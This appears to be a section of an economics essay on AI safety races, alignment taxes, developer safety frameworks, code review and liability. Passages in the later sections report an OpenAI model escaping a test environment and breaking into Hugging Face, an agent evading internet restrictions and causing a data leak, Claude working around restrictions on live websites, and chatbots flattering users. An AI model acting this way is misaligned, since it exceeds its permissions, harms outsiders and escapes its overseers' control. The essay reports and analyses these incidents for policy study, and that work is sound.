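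A higher tax requires a stronger remedy. If the oversight cost 20 instead of 10, courts would have to make the company liable for more than 18% of the outside loss.

Rivals can also harm one another. Suppose ten other companies face the same choice, and each company bears 2 of the outside loss whenever a competitor drops its oversight. A company that drops it alone gains 1. If all eleven drop it, each gains 1 but loses 20 from the other ten doing the same. Each company is still better off dropping it whatever the others do, so they race to the bottom.

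### The number of teams and what they know

Much of the formal work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

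Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 2.

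| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous here. But with a larger µ, extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk. When every team's capability is public, the leader can only be as safe as its lead allows, so it cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close.

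The alignment tax in this model is the capability that a team gives up for each unit of safety. Halving it has the same effect as doubling µ, which makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking. With five teams and an enmity of 1, an 80% cut in the tax would lower the risk from 60% to zero if teams knew no one's capability, not even their own, and from 67% to about 0.5% if they knew only their own. If they knew everyone's, the risk would still be 22%. So a tax above zero can be low enough to stop a race to the bottom, but how low it has to be depends on how closely matched the leaders are and whether they know it.

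Information may be dangerous only in this set-up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

### When cheaper computing makes a race less safe

Jensen and colleagues studied what happens when the price of computing changes. Each firm buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, then

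p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is the system's performance and s is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the spending is, α and β measure how quickly the results grow with spending, and θ measures how much harder safety is to achieve as performance improves. A high θ means a large alignment tax.

If a firm doubles its spending on both safety and performance, s, the odds of safety, changes by a factor of 2^(α−θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 but fall by 16% when θ is 1.5, because the extra performance then creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes. Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical firms, more expensive computing makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. In that case, the rapid fall in computing prices makes a race more dangerous, even though it also makes each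 check of an AI's work cheaper.

A government could instead subsidise one firm. A large enough subsidy puts the firm so far ahead that it can be very safe without losing its lead, but a small one may only intensify the race. Subsidising the firm that worries most about safety can also backfire, because a rival that is only slightly less worried may respond by reducing its own safety efforts. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving many numerical cases but did not prove them. The result for very large subsidies also depends on the winner's prize being fixed. A firm that could earn more by building a better system might spend the subsidy on performance.

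### Racing for a prize that may not be worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

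Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are few firms and raises it if there are many, so a limit on computing could increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

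Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down as well, but the commitment has to be credible. They offer this as one reason AI executives might ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since a common rule would relieve the pressure to keep up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that greater danger makes competitors less careful in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. A competitor that expects to be doomed if it comes second will accept a slim chance of surviving as the winner, and a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which it deploys at an expected loss. Sharing the prize would weaken this incentive, and making developers liable for damage would raise the cost of unsafe deployment. Greater danger has a different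 effect when the firm in second place still has a profitable business to protect.

### How rivals could slow down without a rule

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled that case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no risk as long as neither firm gets ahead of the research. Once one does, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. A careful firm therefore loses time waiting for the research to catch up.

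A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows down, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. These two amounts set the boundaries between three outcomes:

- If the risk from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
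- If it is above (1 − g)α, even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while, so permanent racing is no longer stable.
- If it lies in between, both racing and pacing are stable.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, they earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit when both keep to the safe pace and about 0.345 when both race. A firm with a small lead gets about 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. Both firms would earn about 16% more by keeping to the safe pace together than by racing, but neither wants to slow down without good reason to think the other will follow.

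Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which favours restraint but doesn't guarantee it. If the risk starts at zero and grows steadily as the firms pull ahead, racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development. In that case, shortening the delay that alignment causes would help, but the firms might still fail to coordinate.

Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. Suppose a firm can develop a model in secret for a time L before releasing it. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead of L(1 − g). In the middle range of risk, pacing is stable only if L is short enough. With the values above and a constant risk, the longest L that keeps pacing stable is about seven times as long when the risk is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses AI companies' models,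 track their unreleased work.

Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion because the teams in their model choose a level of safety once, so the leader learns only how close its rival is from any information it gets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting their speed, so information lets each firm respond to cheating, and the prospect of a response discourages it.

### How much a common rule could change

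*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. In the model, three labs go through a takeoff period that lasts from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to use for making AI more capable. It uses 5% for safety and whatever remains for serving customers. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

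The labs hurry for two reasons. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the contest for commercial leadership. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, since two-thirds of the loss falls on its rivals. Gan calls this second effect the hazard externality. Under a common rule, the labs choose one research share that maximises their combined value, so neither reason applies.

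| Conditions | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They don't race for a prize, but each counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

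How much of the problem comes from the contest depends on the order in which Gan removes two forces, the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger they add. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters so much because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives any reward for speed three times as much weight as a lab that counts all of it.

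The rewards can be expressed as a hurdle, which is the smallest reduction in accumulated danger for which a lab would accept one more month of delay. With N labs it equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly rate at which labs discount later profits, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds. With Gan's values, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. A racing lab therefore rejects many delays that would benefit the three labs as a group.

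One lab can't reduce the risk much alone. If it cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that a common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from applying the same limit to every lab. The lab that cuts back also gives up most of its chance at the prize.

Devoting more computing to safety has a limited effect too. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the risk in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs offset part of the extra protection by raising capability research from 50% of their computing to 75%, the most the requirement allows. Adding a common rule on research lowers the risk to 4.1%, and the rule alone, with safety still at 5%, achieves almost as much. Gan concludes that the voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race, since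 it sets no limit on speed.

Gan also considers complete openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger that all of them shared equally. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Actual open releases are late and incomplete, so they would have less effect, and foreign rivals could use them.

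### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The 69 months are a result of the model, but the 18 months and the 75% risk are inputs from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same scenario, the risk is about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would lower the risk by the same amount, and uses this to calculate how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. Gan also assumes that the prize is half of the industry's value and that computing doubles every six months.

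Gan's most important assumption is that racing labs spend 50% of their computing on capability research. Gan then calculates how decisive the contest must be to make them do so, and finds that a year's lead must multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. This figure is not estimated from market data. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would spend only 8% on capability research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as decisive, they would spend 95% and the risk would be 81%.

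The share of the gap that the contest explains also depends on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes the contest first and 20% when Gan removes it second, or 44% on average. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, labs do not settle on the assumed 50%, however strong the contest is.

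A common rule does better than one lab's restraint under a wide range of these assumptions, but the size of the advantage is much less certain. The main case also uses an extreme rule, which nearly halts capability research for more than four extra years. A government that would tolerate only one year's delay would still face a 47% risk. Gan doesn't model enforcement, and a lab that secretly broke the rule would improve its odds of winning.

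The model fixes how much labs spend on safety, so it is less informative about whether a lab would pay for oversight. Gan points out that a lab free to choose would shift computing from customers to safety, since serving customers earns nothing in the model. A company with revenue to protect would lose some of it by doing this, which would make the choice much harder.

### People playing the race

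Experiments can partly test whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants played competing companies. In each round, a safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, and the player in front won 100 points. But the winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the players tied, they split the prize and both faced this risk.

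The incentives are easiest to see when neither player ever changes their move. The table gives one player's expected points in such a race over nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, players do best if both stay safe, but a safe player whose rival is always unsafe gets almost nothing. Players also have a strong incentive to cheat once. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the prize with at most a 10% chance of losing it, for an expected 99 points.

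Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, 340 of whom finished, and included 338 in their main regressions. The data supported neither hypothesis they had registered in advance. People made unsafe moves about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and those who took more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to make unsafe moves.

In exploratory analysis, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move roughly doubled after a rival made one. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind also tended to play unsafe more often than those who were ahead. This evidence is fragile, since the effect was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, the response to a rival's move was only marginally significant (p = 0.057).

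If the response to rivals is real, it fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where firms race because they expect each other to. It would also mean that a single reckless competitor could make the others reckless too. But unsafe moves put only the two players' small winnings at risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would pay to protect outsiders, which the company with the AI adviser failed to do.

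### Language models playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. People also used a much wider variety of strategies than any single model.

Small changes in the instructions could reverse how a model's position in a race affected its behaviour. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers described its company's executive as inclined to take risks, it made unsafe moves 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

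Such models may also understand the game poorly. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but a simulated race can look sensible even when the models playing it are wrong about its current state. These simulations are therefore poor evidence about how human executives would act. They are more relevant to companies that let AI systems make competitive decisions, since two companies with identical incentives might take very different risks depending on which model they used.

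### Applying the models to real firms

A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, which is useful when intuition is unreliable. It is not obvious, for example, that a small subsidy to a careful firm might make a race more dangerous, or that two selfish rivals could keep to a safe pace without a government. But the size of these effects depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as the value of a month's lead. On the OpenRouter marketplace, leading models have usually held first place for only a few months. That could mean a lead is worth little because it soon disappears, or that leads are valuable and companies race hard to take them.

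These models also give firms a stronger reason to be careful than they would have in Christiano's slow drift toward proxies. In most of the models, a disaster destroys the profits or prospects of every competitor. In the slow drift, a company whose AI adviser misleads clients without their ever finding out may go on making money for years. Its expected loss is then closer to the 6 in the opening example than to the full 66, or even below 6, and a rival has little to gain by agreeing to slow down. Restraint that is stable under the threat of a shared catastrophe may not be stable here, so it would have to depend more on liability or a common rule.

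The firms in the models also know what safety costs and how much protection it provides. A real company choosing a method of amplified oversight knows neither very well. It might pay the extra 10 and avoid a loss of only 2, because the overseers miss the same errors as before. This uncertainty makes companies less likely to pay voluntarily. It also makes a common rule harder to write, because a government can more easily require companies to devote 25% of their computing to safety than require that the safety measures work.

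## Whether AI companies and their customers pay for oversight

A developer decides how carefully to train and monitor a model, and the firms that use the model decide how carefully to check its work. A developer may do less of this because it fears losing its lead to a rival, while a software company that skips the checking mostly saves its engineers' time. Developers have also published safety promises, and several have reserved the right to do less if their rivals do.

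### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they intend to have ready before they train or release a model with those capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

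Anthropic had added a similar clause to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. The clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It wrote that some safeguards achieve much less unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own use of them might depend on what other companies did.

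The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a second company's safeguards will stop few attacks. This argument is much weaker when the harm grows with the number of customers. A misleading financial adviser harms its own clients even if many others like it are on the market.

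The clauses could also lead companies to lower their standards in turn, each citing another's lapse. OpenAI's last condition limits this, because two companies that each had to stay stricter than the other could not keep undercutting each other. But one competitor without such a condition could still lead the rest to lower their standards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance, TIME reported. The new policy separated the measures Anthropic would take on its own from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, so it could continue despite a significant risk if it believed it was behind.

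In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it together.

By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework again after a new model, Astra, came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

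### What developers have given up

OpenAI accepted its largest known safety costs after one of its unreleased models escaped from a closed test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI set out plans to secure its research environments, do more alignment research and expand its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work.

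Constantin reported that the new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. This is a rare public figure for how much computing a leading company uses to monitor its own AI. If the overhead applied to all of a developer's work, a fixed number of chips would do only about 83% as much work. If the developer monitored half of its computing, the overall overhead would be 10%. Even 10% matches the performance tax that Leike thought might drive customers away, although customers don't pay directly for the monitoring of research and may never notice it.

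On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and so required stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in these industries.

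OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a TechCrunch report that the pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent training on search tasks found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

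Anthropic had incidents too. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders but makes its tests less realistic, since customers will use the model on the live internet.

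These incidents embarrassed the companies and could have exposed them to claims for damages, so the companies had a selfish reason to respond. A slow drift toward proxies would not give them that reason.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's most striking sacrifice did not follow an incident. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on its risks could keep up. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had taken the opposite view two days earlier.

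On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced some unilateral steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the new model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic had also paused some model launches and begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

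Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher.

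The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can still develop better algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve existing models, and the next model may benefit from this work. On these figures, Anthropic delays pretraining by 14 to 21 days for each day it postpones the danger. That is an inefficient way to slow AI down, but Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment, and the estimate doesn't measure how much safer the model will be as a result.

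Outsiders also can't easily tell how much time Anthropic lost to the delay. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had merely finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A third thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. None of them had evidence about Anthropic's original schedule, which an outsider would need to measure the time-to-deployment tax.

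Amodei's second step was a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, a policy the company describes as an experiment. Lifland estimated that, if Anthropic kept this up while AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommended that the law require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

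The short wait has a larger estimated effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with each new model and applies to Anthropic's most useful research assistant. It also seems to disrupt Anthropic's work little, since during those 14 days the company can still sell the model, use it for safety research and rely on its predecessor for everything else.

Critics thought the 14-day wait was much too short. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing that it slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the proposed speed to 85 in light of the 14-day figure. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days at most.

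Anthropic has shown that a leading company will accept a delay of weeks without a common rule, but no company has yet shown that it will accept a delay of years. Lifland believed that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any company's lead.

### A limit that rivals could share

Both companies would prefer a limit that also binds their competitors. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 50% lowers the perplexity to 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

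Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. A developer that neglected oversight would have to stop at the limit, so companies would need to spend on oversight to keep competing.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step and admitted that they showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Outsiders could not check the figures, which came from the company's private code. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. 凤凰网 noted that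 they did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy for developers to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

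In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much AI progress a limit on perplexity would fail to prevent. Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially once companies could improve their models only through training after pretraining.

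Kaplan's third drawback matters most for the drift towards proxies. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results that someone can score. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Christiano worried about, and would make good oversight of the scores more important. The monitoring milestone in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover reinforcement learning too.

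### Checking the code that AI writes

Overseeing AI mainly takes up employees' time at the firms that use it. Software offers the best evidence because programmers record every change, and many companies already require a second person to read a change before it is merged into the shared program.

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026). It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's recorded history. A colleague or a testing program may still check the rest before release. About 38% said reviewing AI's code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

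Reviewers also have more to read. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a report by the analytics company Faros AI, examined records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes per developer than teams that used it little, and their changes were 154% larger on average. Their reviews took 91% longer, and they had 9% more bugs per developer. The two groups may differ in other ways, so AI may not have caused all of these differences.

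In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, examined the code in 470 proposed changes to open-source software. It found an average of 10.8 problems in each change written with AI and 6.4 in each change written by people alone. CodeRabbit used its own tool to find the problems, and the AI changes may have been larger or harder. Coding models have improved a great deal since these data were collected. All three companies profit when customers worry about code quality, but the fact that they have customers shows that firms buy some oversight.

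As AI gets faster, human review takes up a growing share of the work. Suppose a programmer needs eight hours to write a change and a colleague needs one hour to review it. Review adds 12.5% to the time. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour of the programmer's time, the same review adds 200%. The firm is still far better off, since the whole job takes an hour and a half instead of nine hours. But a rival that skips the review now saves two-thirds of the time, whereas before it would have saved only a ninth.

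The rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, shows how much faster AI can produce code than people can review it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At 500 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful work, a reviewer would need about 1,070 hours to read that much code. That is nearly 27 working weeks, or 17 times as long as the translation took. To read it all within the 11 days, the engineer would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour around the clock.

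The people supervising the rewrite therefore can't have read every line carefully, so confidence in the result has to rest mainly on tests and other automatic checks. These suit a translation unusually well because the old program already does what the new one should do, and engineers can run the same tests on both and look for differences. They may still miss a fault that no test covers, such as a security hole that appears only under attack. The company that made the decision also had an interest in showing what Claude could do, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

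A firm that asks AI to design a new pricing system or choose its investments has no old version to compare the result with. Tests can show that the pricing system runs and that revenue rises, but not whether it raises revenue by confusing customers. If managers get used to approving half a million lines of code based on test results, they may also approve the pricing system because revenue rose. That would save the firm money, but it would be an example of Christiano's drift towards proxies.

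### What customers reward

A firm has the most reason to check AI-written code when the firm itself would bear the damage. An online shop may pay a reviewer to catch an error that would shut it down for a day, but it has less reason to look for a flaw that leaks customers' data months later.

Buyers sometimes refuse to pay even for their own safety. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only 2% of its buyers took them. Buyers' tastes can change. Carmakers now advertise their safety records, and many parents pay extra for safer baby products. But these buyers are protecting themselves or their families, and they can look up crash test results. The buyer of an AI adviser has no equivalent test for whether it will still be honest about things the buyer can't check.

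Leike gave an early example from AI in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI launched the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 with cautious safeguards that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For instance, Stable Diffusion was free to download and modify, which would have attracted users even with identical safeguards. Some customers may have left DALL·E 2 because of its safeguards, but we can't tell from this case how many did.

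Microsoft has proposed to accept a similar disadvantage. In September 2026 it published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, which ranks human control above finishing a task. A model that can't complete a task within the rules must fail it, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. This requirement would rule out the workarounds that Anthropic found in Claude's behaviour. It would also visibly lower the models' performance, and a customer whose task fails may try a competitor's model that completes it.

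So far, Microsoft has only stated what it is willing to give up. It had not used the draft in training when it published it, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A better test of its willingness will come when customers start to complain about failed tasks. Some customers may welcome the failures: a bank would probably rather have an agent stop than bypass an access control, because the bank would have to answer for the breach.

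Employees can also reward caution. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a company benefits from adopting a responsible practice, which leads others to copy it. In *Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. After a few recruits did so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company could earn back some of the cost of oversight by hiring better people.

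Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this mechanism but worried that candidates might praise a practice because they thought Anthropic wanted to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits cared about it. His larger objection was that Anthropic influences rivals most by staying at the frontier, but staying there also pushes them to build superintelligence sooner. Recruits can also judge a company only on what they know about it. They may notice whether it lets in outside evaluators, but they can't easily tell whether its overseers catch subtle errors.

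### Lawsuits and insurance

Lawsuits could give AI companies a financial reason to invest in oversight even when their customers don't. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

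Courts have not yet decided what OpenAI owes, if anything, but the suits already give developers a reason to reconsider some profitable behaviour. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people were more inclined to return to the flattering chatbot, but if a jury found that similar flattery had contributed to a user's delusions, the damages could outweigh the extra business. As with the AI financial adviser discussed earlier, even a small share of liability may make oversight worth paying for.

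Liability works best when a particular person suffers a serious injury and can trace it to a product. For example, a family can describe what a chatbot told their child. With the slow failures in Christiano's scenario, such as a police force that learns to suppress complaints, there may be no one who can sue.

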